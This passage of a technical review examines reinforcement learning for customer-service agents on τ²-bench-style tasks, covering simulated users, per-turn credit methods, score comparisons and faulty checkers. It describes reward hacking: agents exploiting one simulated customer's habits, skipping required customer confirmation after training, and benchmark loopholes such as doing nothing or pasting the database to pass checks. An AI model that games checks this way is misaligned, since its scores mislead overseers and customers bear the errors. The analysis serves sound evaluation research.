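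The retail results also appear to show unequal error rates in practice. The same simulated user, on the same tasks, caused more than twice as many failures with GLM-5.2 as with Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 scored higher overall, 85.1% against 81.6%, but GLM-5.2 scored higher, 91.2% against 89.3%, when trials that failed because of the user are excluded. In training, a reward based on the raw results would have favoured Qwen3.5's way of handling customers, even though GLM-5.2 itself made fewer mistakes.

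The two-point lead is too small to settle which agent is better, and it depends on one model's judgement of who was at fault. GLM-5.2 was also talking to a copy of itself, which may have affected the conversations. But the difference in user-caused failures is fairly large and supports the idea that e depends on both the agent and the simulated user.

### Learning one user's habits

A simulated user that makes no fatal errors can still be poorly suited to training. Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without supervised fine-tuning, on part of the LOGIGEN tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at a temperature of 0.1, where its wording hardly varies, and at 1.0, where it varies much more.

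The agent trained with the predictable customer learned faster and earned more reward in training than the agent trained at temperature 1.0. When DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the customer in the τ²-bench tests, the first agent's scores stayed high throughout training. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, that agent's retail score peaked after 600 to 700 steps and then fell sharply. The scores of the agent trained at temperature 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and it eventually overtook the first agent.

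Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. They suggest that the agent learned to phrase its questions so that DeepSeek-V3.2 would give extra hints or more favourable replies. They support this with score curves but give no examples of such questions, so a simpler explanation is also possible. The agent may have met too little variety and become used to one customer's way of speaking, without exploiting any weakness.

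In either case, the checker could not have prevented the problem. The reward was based on the final database, and the agent did reach the target states in training, but it learned to do so in a way that depended on how one model simulated the customer. This differs from an agent that is rewarded for bad work, because this agent does the task correctly, though only with that simulated customer.

A low temperature probably also reduces the simulated user's random mistakes, which would account for some of the extra training reward. A developer who lowers the temperature to make the user more reliable may therefore also make its wording more uniform. Fine-tuning could, in principle, make the user more accurate without this side effect. Gao and colleagues ran their simulated user at temperature 1.0.

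Changing the size of the user model does not dependably fix these errors. In a small experiment, *Not Every User Says It All* compared agents trained with one of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b, as the simulated customer. After four passes through the tasks, each agent did better than the other with the customer it had trained with. After eight, that pattern had disappeared, and all the differences were within the noise.

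### Customers who are only partly heard

Most simulated users answer every question fully and clearly. *Not Every User Says It All* tested whether training with less helpful users makes an agent more robust. It left the simulated user unchanged, but each sentence of its replies had a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced by an "inaudible" marker before the agent received it. The simulated user wasn't told which sentences were replaced. If a customer said she wanted to return a water bottle, gave the order number and asked for a refund to her card, the agent might receive everything except the order number.

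The customer's goal and knowledge stay the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of missing information. The missing information also makes the reward depend more on luck, because one rollout may lose a polite phrase while another loses a booking date.

These are the results for agents with 4 billion parameters, all trained with plain GRPO, on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ's bookings:

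| Sentences lost in training | τ²-bench retail, none lost in test (%) | τ²-bench retail, 40% lost in test (%) | ToolWOZ, none lost in test (%) | ToolWOZ, 40% lost in test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained agent | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| none | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Every agent did worse when the customer's replies lost sentences during the test, and training on such replies did not help. On τ²-bench, the agent trained on complete replies scored highest whether or not sentences were lost during the test, and training on incomplete replies lowered scores by 7 to 9 points when the customer's test replies were complete. On ToolWOZ, the differences were smaller than the 6.1-point spread across three runs of one configuration. Mixing loss rates during training, or raising the rate gradually, also made no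 clear difference.

Not asking about what they had missed explains few of the agents' failures. A prompt that warned the agent about incomplete replies made it ask five times as often after a loss, but its success rate hardly changed. On τ²-bench, the agent trained with 40% loss already asked in 76% of cases when it had missed an order number, name or similar detail, and it recovered most of these details.

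A further test suggests that when the agent asks the user to repeat a lost reply matters more than how often it asks. The researchers took 150 ToolWOZ conversations at points where a lost reply seemed important and continued each in several ways. Restoring the lost reply raised the reward by 11 points. A single request to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, while a request after every loss recovered only 12%. An audit later found that some of these points were mislabelled, and in the 105 correctly labelled cases the single request recovered 25%. Telling the agent which booking details it still lacked recovered 14%, so knowing what was missing was not enough.

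In these τ²-bench experiments, training with a customer whose every answer arrived made the agent more likely to go ahead without receiving a yes, a problem the success rates don't show. The business rules require an explicit yes, but the reward did not depend on it. When the software removed the customer's "yes", the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training, the agent went ahead 78% of the time. It had little reason to wait for the answer during training, because a cooperative customer almost always agrees to a change that the customer requested.

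### Comparing turns in the same situation

Plain GRPO gives a whole rollout one advantage, so it penalizes a well-timed question if the conversation later fails because of a lost sentence. *Not Every User Says It All* proposes State-Grouped Policy Optimization (STAGPO), which compares individual turns from rollouts that have reached a similar point.

Before each action, the agent writes a short note that the customer can't see. It lists what the task needs, what is still missing and what the last few tool calls returned. Software reduces the note to a key, such as "restaurant booking; area, food and party size known; last search found results". When turns from at least three of the eight rollouts have the same key, the method compares their outcomes. Each of these turns receives

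$$A_{\text{turn}} = A_{\text{rollout}} + \frac{G - \bar{G}}{\sigma}, \qquad G = 0.95^{\,T-t}\,R$$

where A_rollout is the ordinary GRPO advantage, R is the reward, and T − t is the number of turns left in the rollout. Ḡ is the average of G over the turns with the same key, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for the task. The method limits the added term to between −3 and 3.

In a constructed example from the paper, the agent has every detail of a restaurant booking except the day in three of eight rollouts. In two of these it asks for the day and later succeeds, and in the third it tries to book without the day and fails. Half of the eight rollouts succeed, so σ is 0.5 and the ordinary advantages are +1 and −1. The average Ḡ is 0.544. The turn that tries to book without the day therefore gets an advantage of −1 + (0 − 0.544)/0.5 = −2.09, while the two turns that ask for it get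 more than +1. As a result, training concentrates on the decision whether to ask for the day, which is where the three rollouts diverged.

The note doesn't have to be correct, because if the agent makes the same mistake in several rollouts, their turns still receive the same key and remain comparable. An attempt to reward the agent for accurate notes lowered its task reward in training.

On ToolWOZ with 40% of sentences lost in the test, the 4-billion-parameter agents scored as follows:

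| Method | Trained on complete replies (%) | Trained with 40% lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| STAGPO | 80.8 | 81.5 |

Nearly all of this agent's gain came from STAGPO itself rather than from the incomplete replies, although the paper presents STAGPO as a way to make training with such replies useful. The smaller agent, with 2 billion parameters, benefited more from incomplete replies, scoring 76.8% after training on them and 72.9% after training on complete ones.

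STAGPO also starts with a small amount of SFT on 33 of the agent's own conversations. The GRPO agents in the table didn't have this step, but it is unlikely to explain the difference. When the smaller agent had the same SFT and then trained with plain GRPO on incomplete replies, it reached only 62.5%, and writing the notes without using them for comparisons gave 60.1%.

The evidence from τ²-bench is weaker. With 40% of sentences lost, the larger STAGPO agent scored 42.7%, compared with 39.2% for GRPO and 41.7% for GRPO with mixed loss rates. STAGPO also had a different reward there, with partial credit for correct database writes. In both benchmarks, a marker showed the agent where a sentence was missing, but a real customer who forgets to mention something leaves no such marker.

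### A simulated user trained on human conversations

*MIMESIS* tries to make the simulated user more realistic. General-purpose models are trained to be helpful and explicit, which makes them easier to serve than real customers. On τ-bench, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82% to 84% when leading commercial models played the customer.

MIMESIS, from a team led by Meta, trains models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in three steps to play the user. The models first learn to predict what people write next in conversations with AI assistants. They then learn from conversations in which people also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, so that the simulated user produces a private thought before it speaks. Finally, reinforcement learning teaches them 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as gradually changing the requirements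 or not cooperating with a request for clarification. The reward in this step depends on whether the behaviour appears, comes at a suitable moment, sounds natural and is consistent with the facts of the task.

The larger model then served as the customer in the eight UserRL gyms, three of which the researchers kept for testing. They compared the resulting agent with one trained with GPT-5.5 as the customer, testing both with nine other language models as customers. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 against 26.1 for the other agent.

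This supports Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of simulated user affects how well an agent copes with new ones. It is weaker evidence about real customers, because all nine test users were language models. A language model also determines part of the score in six of the eight gyms, so this is not a clean test of training with checkers.

This result need not conflict with the finding that incomplete replies didn't help, because the two kinds of difficulty are different. If a MIMESIS user withholds something in the customer-support scenarios used to train these behaviours, it must still have the information, so the agent can get it by handling the conversation better. When a sentence is removed at random, the agent may lose reward even after asking a good question. This may be why the MIMESIS behaviours improved the agents while random removal mostly added noise, but no experiment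 has compared them directly.

The simulated user's private thoughts are also used to coach the agent. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the user's thoughts on each of the agent's replies and writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent is given the note and rates the original reply, and training most strongly reinforces the words that the note makes more likely. The agent doesn't see these notes during conversations. Coaching raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1.

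The coaching note also brings the simulated user's opinion back into training, alongside the task reward. If the user wrongly believes that an exchange has gone through, the note may repeat the mistake, and a checker that scores only the final database does not affect the note's content.

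## Learning from one pass or fail per conversation

Even with an exact checker and a simulated user that makes no mistakes, the agent receives one number for a whole conversation. Conversations in Zhao and colleagues' training runs averaged 21 to 23 turns. A pass or fail carries one bit of information when both results are equally likely and less otherwise. Once an agent passes a task 95% of the time, each result carries an average of 0.29 bits.

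GRPO applies this one result to every turn. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* points out that a useful question, an error and its later repair all receive the same advantage. *TRACE* (2026), a training method for search agents, focuses on failed rollouts, where many good steps receive the same negative advantage as the mistake that caused the failure.

Much of this evens out over many rollouts. If asking for the order number makes success more likely, the question will appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, and its average advantage will be positive. But if the agent makes the same wasted search in every rollout, the search has an average advantage of zero, so training does not discourage it. Some waste does disappear. Zhao and colleagues' agents called the calculator, a "think" tool and the transfer to a human less often as training went on. A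 limit of 30 turns per conversation may have contributed, because an agent that wastes turns can run out of them.

### Groups with nothing to compare

A group of rollouts that all pass or all fail gives GRPO no differences to learn from. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the group has G rollouts, the chance of such a uniform group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Agent's success rate on the task | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
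|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 98% or 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes how this leaves hard tasks with hardly any training signal at the start and mastered tasks with hardly any at the end. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, the share of tasks with only failed rollouts fell during training, while the share with only successful ones rose.

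Gao and colleagues leave uniform groups out of each batch. They tested this filtering and the size of the batch on the airline tasks, starting from a fine-tuned agent with a pass^1 of 60.0% and a pass^4 of 38.0%:

| Tasks × rollouts per task | Total rollouts | Uniform groups | pass^1 (%) | pass^4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 32 | 256 | removed | 64.0 | 40.0 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | removed | 66.0 | 40.0 |
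| 32 × 16 | 512 | removed | 69.5 | 54.0 |
| 8 × 64 | 512 | removed | 70.5 | 52.0 |
| 8 × 64 | 512 | kept | 65.0 | 40.0 |

The total number of rollouts mattered more than how they were divided among tasks. Many tasks with small groups of rollouts did about as well as a few tasks with large groups, although large groups are much less likely to contain only passes or only failures.

In Gao and colleagues' method, every rollout in a uniform group has an advantage of zero, so it adds nothing to the update. Uniform groups are therefore more likely to hurt training by taking up places in the batch that informative groups could have filled than by adding noise, which is the explanation Gao and colleagues give. The table fits this, since the batch of 512 with uniform groups did no better than a filtered batch of 256.

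If each of the 50 airline tasks had four attempts, the 5.5-point gain from filtering amounts to 11 conversations. The difference in pass^4 is easier to trust because the three weaker settings all ended at 40% and the two stronger ones at 52% and 54%. Larger batches also require twice as many conversations per update.

### Measuring the spread across an environment

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, a lone failure among eight rollouts gets an advantage of −2.65. Cai and colleagues reduce this effect in AutoForge by calculating the standard deviation over all the tasks in a batch that share an environment, meaning the same database and tools:

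$$A_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij} - \text{mean}_j(R_{ij})}{\text{std}_{i,j}(R_{ij})}$$

R_ij is the reward of rollout j on task i. The mean still covers only the rollouts of one task, so the agent isn't penalised for attempting a hard task. The standard deviation covers every rollout of every task in the environment.

Suppose a batch contains two tasks from one environment, and the agent passes seven of eight rollouts on the first and four of eight on the second. The combined standard deviation is 0.46. The lone failure on the first task gets an advantage of −1.89, where ordinary GRPO would give it −2.65. The rollouts of the second task get +1.08 or −1.08 instead of +1 or −1. The smaller penalty for the lone failure depends on the tasks varying in difficulty. If the agent passed seven of eight rollouts on every task in the environment, the combined standard deviation would equal each group's own, and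 the lone failures would still get −2.65.

Cai and colleagues compare the two calculations with a pair of training curves, in which the environment-wide version had a higher and steadier reward. They don't give benchmark scores for an agent trained the ordinary way, so the size of the benefit after training is unknown. A higher training reward alone is weak evidence, because in LOGIGEN the agent with the higher training reward performed worse with an unfamiliar simulated user.

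### Repairing a rollout when all of them fail

Filtering saves computation on tasks the agent always fails, but it doesn't help the agent learn them. The method in *Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) steps in when every rollout in a group fails. The researchers noticed that such failures often begin with one early mistake. In telecom, for example, the agent may repeatedly call a function on the customer's phone as if it were one of its own tools, instead of asking the customer to run it.

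The method uses copies of the agent in three roles. A validator is given the task's scoring criteria and looks for the step that went wrong. A corrector rewrites that step in the agent's style, and a verifier rejects the new version if it contains information the agent could not have had. The conversation then continues, and the repaired rollout replaces one of the failed rollouts in the group. A further filter discards rewritten steps that the agent would have been very unlikely to produce itself.

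This relaxes the rule that the agent must never see its target, so training would reinforce any leak that the verifier missed.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench-style tasks and found that their method did better than the usual reinforcement learning methods across five benchmarks. A pass or fail alone was enough for ordinary GRPO to raise retail from 45.6% to 67.5% and airline from 31.0% to 46.5%, but telecom stayed at 36.8%.

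They attribute such stalls to a lack of successful rollouts, but that can't fully explain the stall in telecom unless the training tasks were harder than the test tasks. Averaged over one to four attempts per task, the untrained agent already solved 57% of the telecom test tasks at least once. If the training tasks were about as difficult, many groups of rollouts would have contained a success. An unreliable simulated user could also have held the agent back.

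### Rewards for single turns

Rewarding each turn separately is a more obvious remedy. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) tried this on airline tasks, and at first it made their agents worse.

Their first set of rewards looks sensible. A tool call that exactly matched one in the reference solution earned 1.0, a look-up 0.3 and any other database write 0.1, while a call that produced an error cost 0.1. The training method, Multi-Turn GRPO, combines these rewards with the result of the conversation:

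$$A_{i,k} = A^{\text{outcome}}_i + \sum_{l \ge k} A^{\text{turn}}_{i,l}$$

The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage of rollout i. Each term in the sum compares the reward on one turn with the rewards that the other rollouts earned at the same point. Turn k gets credit for its own reward and the rewards on all later turns.

The reward for look-ups has little effect in this comparison because most rollouts look something up at the same points and earn the same 0.3. On average, a look-up had an advantage of about +0.05 from its own reward, while a failed conversation had an outcome advantage of about −0.87. Leaving later turns aside, a look-up in a failed conversation therefore had a total advantage of about −0.82, so training discouraged an action that the designers meant to encourage.

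But this can't explain why the agents got worse. Ordinary GRPO would have discouraged the same look-up slightly more, giving it −0.87, and both methods encourage it in successful conversations.

A 30-billion-parameter agent trained with the per-turn rewards passed 54% of the test conversations, compared with 68% for an agent trained by the same method on the final result alone. The paper's claim that careless per-turn rewards can lower the pass rate by 14 points comes from this comparison. However, the better agent was also trained at three times the learning rate, and Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the gap to that. By their estimate, the per-turn rewards lowered the pass rate by roughly 4 points.

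The comparison is somewhat fairer for a smaller agent with 4 billion parameters, because its two training runs used closer learning rates. The agent scored 63.8% before training, 64.6% after training on the final result alone and 57.3% after training with per-turn rewards. However, the run with per-turn rewards was nearly twice as long, and the other run also declined sharply soon after it was measured.

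To correct the rewards, Modecrua and colleagues checked which kinds of turn distinguish successful conversations from failed ones in 5,952 rollouts. Look-ups were equally common in both, so they lowered the reward for look-ups from 0.3 to 0. Writes that didn't match the reference occurred almost entirely in failed conversations, so they lowered the reward for those writes from 0.1 to −0.1. The procedure then recalculates the advantages, checks that each kind of turn is encouraged or discouraged as intended, and repeats if necessary.

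They also changed the formula so that the final result has less influence on early turns:

$$A_{i,k} = \text{norm}\Big(\sum_{l \ge k} 0.9^{\,l-k}\, r_{i,l} + 0.9^{\,K-k}\, o_i\Big) + 0.3\,A^{\text{outcome}}_i$$

Here r is the reward for a turn, o is the final result, K is the number of turns, and "norm" is the usual comparison with the group. Twenty turns before the end, the final result has a weight of only 0.12 inside the brackets. The last term keeps a weaker version of the ordinary advantage for every turn.

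The calibrated rewards brought the larger agent to 69.5% and the smaller one to 66.7%, 1.5 and 2.1 points more than training on the final result alone. These gains are too small to be convincing. The smaller agent's 66.7% is the top of a reported range that starts at 59.1%, which is below the agent's score before training. The larger agent's pass^4 reportedly rose from 44% to 53%, but the paper describes 50 tasks with four attempts each, so pass^4 can only change in steps of two percentage points and 53% is impossible.

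Another drawback of the method is that an agent loses reward along the way when its writes differ from the reference, even if it reaches the right final state. Scoring only the final state avoids this.

### Penalties for steps backwards

LOGIGEN's proximity score avoids that problem because it compares the database with the target after each turn and doesn't need a reference sequence. Zeng and colleagues use the score more cautiously than Modecrua and colleagues used their first rewards. If a turn moves the database away from the target or breaks a rule, they add the turn's negative reward to its advantage. They give no bonus for progress, because the step may not have been the best one and a bonus might make training converge on a mediocre approach.

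Suppose a task requires changes to three rows. The agent makes two of them, changes a wrong row, reverses that mistake and finishes the task. The wrong change lowers proximity from 0.67 to 0.33. If half the group succeeded, the rollout's advantage is +1, and the penalty reduces it to 1 − 0.33 = +0.67 for the turn with the mistake. Training therefore still reinforces the mistake, though less than the other turns, whereas Zeng and colleagues say the penalty makes the agent suppress harmful actions even in successful rollouts. The penalty outweighs the rollout's advantage only if the mistake is larger or most of the group succeeded.

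Zeng and colleagues compared this method with ordinary GRPO at two model sizes. With the penalties, the 8-billion-parameter agent learned faster and reached a clearly higher reward. The difference was small for the 32-billion-parameter agent, and they suggest that larger models can learn which steps mattered without the penalties. On τ²-bench, the agents trained with penalties scored higher at both sizes. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of final scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

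*RLVP* (2026) argues that the benefit of rewarding intermediate progress depends on training conditions, such as whether the optimizer limits the size of its updates. The customer-service experiments are consistent with this. Broad bonuses did harm in one badly matched comparison, while penalties tied to the database helped a small agent. STAGPO, which compares turns from similar situations, did well on bookings without a hand-set reward for each kind of turn.

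*TRACE* measures progress by how much each tool call raises the probability that a separate, frozen model assigns to the correct answer. This suits search tasks with short answers. In customer service, the equivalent of the answer would be a set of database changes, and nobody has tested the method there.

### What the trained agents achieve

Gao and colleagues report results after each stage of training. These are the scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, with a separate agent for each domain:

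| Domain | Measure | Before training (%) | After SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | pass^1 | 28.5 | 85.4 | 95.6 |
| | pass^4 | 18.4 | 70.8 | 86.0 |
| Airline | pass^1 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 70.5 |
| | pass^4 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Retail | pass^1 | 54.2 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| | pass^4 | 34.2 | 44.7 | 48.2 |

SFT accounts for 85% of the total pass^1 gain in telecom and 72% in retail, but only 28% in airline. Imitation evidently taught the agent most of the phone repairs. In airline, where success depends most on applying the business rules, the agent gained more from its own attempts than from imitation.

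After supervised fine-tuning, the telecom agent already solved every task at least once in four attempts, so reinforcement learning made it more reliable on those tasks rather than adding new ones it could solve. This is expected, since the method can only reinforce successes the agent already sometimes produces.

A company would probably prefer one agent for all its customers. Gao and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 on the three domains together and reached 71.0% on airline, 79.0% on retail and 93.0% on telecom. Training a separate agent of that size for each domain gave 73.0%, 75.0% and 98.3%. Mixing the data hurt the smaller model more. After SFT on all three domains, it scored 70.4% on telecom, 15 points less than after SFT on telecom alone.

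Three other systems also train against checkers. The table shows τ²-bench pass^1 before training, after SFT and after reinforcement learning:

| System and starting model | Simulated user in training | Simulated user in test | Retail (%) | Airline (%) | Telecom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL-SEA, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | fine-tuned Qwen3-30B | GPT-4.1 | 54.2 → 69.1 → 75.0 | 56.0 → 60.0 → 70.5 | 28.5 → 85.4 → 95.6 |
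| MUA-RL, Qwen3-32B without reasoning | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | 50.2 → 58.2 → 67.3 | 23.5 → 31.1 → 45.4 | 24.8 → 19.3 → 28.3 |
| AutoForge, Qwen3-Thinking-30B-A3B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 58.8 → not given → 74.8 | 58.0 → not given → 62.0 | 26.3 → not given → 76.3 |
| LOGIGEN, Qwen3-32B with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.3 → 65.3 → 85.1 | 42.0 → 50.8 → 64.7 | 26.9 → 71.9 → 88.6 |

Zhao and colleagues' MUA-RL, from August 2025, is the only one of the four trained on the original τ-bench tasks. It was trained on all 165, so its scores on them, 72.6% on retail and 46.5% on airline, partly reflect familiarity. τ²-bench includes revised versions of the same two domains. Its telecom domain was new to the agent, which scored only 3.5 points above the untrained model there. Zhao and colleagues also trained an agent by reinforcement learning without SFT, and it scored 61.6% on τ²-bench retail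 and 41.0% on airline, higher than SFT alone but lower than the two stages together.

LOGIGEN offers the clearest comparison between reinforcement learning and more imitation. The reinforcement learning agents in the table began with SFT on about 3,000 conversations. Zeng and colleagues also trained agents by SFT alone on all 20,000 of their conversations:

| Model size | SFT on 3,000 conversations (%) | The same, then reinforcement learning (%) | SFT on 20,000 conversations (%) |
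|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 53.5 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | 62.7 | 79.5 | 77.5 |

Averaged over the three domains, reinforcement learning added 17 to 18 points to the short SFT stage, but the additional examples added almost the same amount. The reinforcement learning run was also far larger, with 512,000 practice conversations (eight rollouts in each of 64,000 task slots).

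The checker is still useful, because it also selected the examples from a stronger model's conversations. So a checker can help even a developer who never uses reinforcement learning, as long as there is a stronger model to imitate. Reinforcement learning matters more when there isn't one.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

LOGIGEN's agent has the highest retail score in the table and AReaL-SEA's has the highest telecom score, but this doesn't show which training method is better, because the papers report different scores even for the same models without further training. For the original Qwen3-8B on telecom, Zhao and colleagues measured 19.1%, Zeng and colleagues 23.3%, and Chen and colleagues 36.8%. For the original Qwen3-32B on airline, Zhao and colleagues measured 23.5% and Zeng and colleagues 42.0%.

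Some of the difference comes from reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues switched off. The choice of simulated user also affects the scores. GPT-4.1 played the customer in three of the systems' tests and DeepSeek-V3.2 in the fourth, and changing only the test user moved AutoForge's telecom score by 14 points. AutoForge and LOGIGEN also used the same model to play the customer in training and testing, which favours an agent that has learned that model's habits. Gao and colleagues trained a specialist for each domain, while the agents in the other three rows each had to handle all the domains.

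Within each paper, the model and the test stay the same, so the gain from each stage is more reliable than the ranking of final scores across papers.

Comparisons with commercial models have similar problems and also go out of date quickly. Gao and colleagues' larger airline agent scored 73.0%, matching Gemini 3.0 Pro and beating GPT-5's 62.5%. Gao and colleagues copied the commercial scores from the public leaderboard, and the models all date from 2025. Their table lists identical telecom results for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking at every value of k, which looks like a copying error. Zeng and colleagues list different scores for the two models, 95.8% for GPT-5 and 98.2% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

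By May 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%, so the telecom tasks hardly distinguish the best models any more. Steel.dev, which also collects τ-bench scores, warns that prompts, tool descriptions and the number of attempts vary between the organisations that submit results.

The newer tests in the family were much harder when they appeared. In τ³-bench's banking domain, GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of the tasks, and about 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed. The four training papers predate this domain, so they don't show whether their agents could cope with a large collection of documents. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026) had models build a complete customer-service agent from a company's records and a client's requirements. The best model, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of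 their test conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents written by experts.

For τ³-bench, Barres and colleagues also corrected existing airline, retail and telecom tasks in which the expected actions were wrong or the instructions were ambiguous. An agent tested on the earlier versions could lose points for doing the right thing. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon, and others came from outside contributors, including Anthropic. In October 2026, Yano and colleagues wrote that the revised benchmark still contained tasks that no agent could solve or that had more than one correct outcome, and that its way of combining scores overestimated some models.

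## When the checker is wrong or can be exploited

A fault in a task distorts the score if the task is used for testing, but it changes the agent's behavior if the task is used for training. A checker makes the same mistake whenever the same final state comes up, and reinforcement learning adapts the agent to that mistake. Training discourages correct work when the checker fails a completed task (a false negative) and reinforces failure when it passes a failed one (a false positive).

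Scoring errors are common. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks, including τ²-bench's retail tasks, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). Two of the benchmarks use a model judge, so this isn't an error rate for checkers alone. In the other two, which score by program, the causes included overly strict state comparisons, wrong reference answers and searches for an exact string in the agent's message.

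### Wrong targets and unstated requirements

The most direct fault is an error in the target state. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page for agents, reports problems in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks. A companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes them. Some targets contain the wrong passenger details or a value of the wrong data type. Others contradict the business rules, for example by including a cancellation that the rules forbid. Some tasks request changes that are impossible because the dates have passed, and some are ambiguous.

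Agents can still pass many of the faulty tasks. The highest score on the leaderboard is 58.8%, but only 52% of the tasks are free of known faults, so the top agent must have passed some faulty ones. If the target includes a flight cancellation that the rules forbid, an agent must break the rules to pass.

A checker can also require something that the task's instructions don't ask for. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and found 28 tasks that needed repair, about a third of the benchmark. In one of them, the checker required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention.

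Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for false negatives in 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents in these benchmarks operate websites and desktop programs. Two language models judged every run, and people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The audit found 15.3% of the verdicts to be wrong:

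| Benchmark | Runs scored as failures | Agent had completed the task | Task was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

WorkArena is the closest of the five to customer service, because its checker reads records and fields in a company's software. The audit found no errors in its 24 runs, which is encouraging, but a checker with a true error rate of 10% would produce the same result about 8% of the time. The sample contained only runs that the checkers had marked as failures, so the audit can't show how often they pass a run that should have failed.

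### Rules with more than one reading

Sometimes the target is only one of several correct outcomes. *SABER* (2025) found retail tasks in τ-bench where the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file. An agent can follow that request and still charge a card that doesn't match the target.

The business rules can also fail to determine the outcome. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) read τ²-bench's rules clause by clause and then examined 1,968 runs by three models. Cao found 15 gaps in the airline rules and two in the retail rules. Seven airline tasks depend on such a gap.

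Two of the seven are about compensation. The rules mention a certificate that the agent can offer after it has confirmed the facts and changed or cancelled the reservation. Agents usually withheld the certificate because they took the change or cancellation as a condition, but the target includes it. Only one of 24 attempts passed. Another gap concerns basic economy tickets. The agent may not modify their flights, but it may upgrade the cabin, and it may modify flights in the higher cabins. The rules don't specify whether it may upgrade a ticket and then modify the flights, so some runs did this and others refused.

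The models passed 37% of their attempts at the seven tasks and 51% at the rest. Cao takes this as evidence that ambiguity lowers scores, but the audit looked for affected tasks only among those with at least one failed run, which lowers the average for the seven. The clauses are better evidence, because a reader can see that they allow two answers.

None of the retail tasks was affected, because the tools close both gaps in the rules. For example, the rules don't specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying its items, but the modification changes the order's status, and the tools then reject any further change. This supports putting rules into code where possible, as LOGIGEN does with database triggers.

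### Checks that pass a failed task

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the correct outcome is to change nothing, for instance because a ticket is non-refundable. An agent that returns only empty replies passes all of these tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that this agent's 38% on the airline tasks is higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

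In these tasks, an agent that carefully refuses a request leaves the database in the same state as an agent that does nothing, so comparing the database with the target state can't distinguish the two, even if the target state is correct.

Tasks that require no change can push a weak agent towards doing nothing. They make up 38% of the airline tasks. Suppose an agent passes half of these and 20% of the others. Its average reward is 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.31, and it could raise this to 0.38 by doing nothing in every conversation. An agent that already handled most of the other tasks would lose reward that way, so the danger is greatest early in training.

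The check on the agent's messages has a similar weakness. In about 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required answer is text from the database, and the checker only searches for that text. An agent that pasted the whole database into the conversation would pass.

### Tools that do not do what they report

Comparing states also relies on the tools working as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) turned tool descriptions into testable conditions and compared them with what the tools did. Across 34 tools in four benchmarks, it confirmed seven defects, two of them in τ²-bench.

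The telecom tool that adds mobile data to a phone line should, according to its description, work only on active lines, but someone has disabled the code that checks this. In a test, the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line, billed the customer $80 and reported success. The airline tool for cancelling reservations never makes the cancelled seats available again. The program logs a message about this, but the agent can't see the log.

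Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether the telecom defect can change a reward by editing the reference solutions of 1,120 tasks that use the tool. In each solution, they inserted a step that suspended the line before the data was added and another that resumed it afterwards. τ²-bench's scoring program passed all 1,120 edited sequences. When they restored the missing check, the tool refused to add the data and all 1,120 failed. The scoring program therefore rewards an agent for a purchase that the tool should have blocked.

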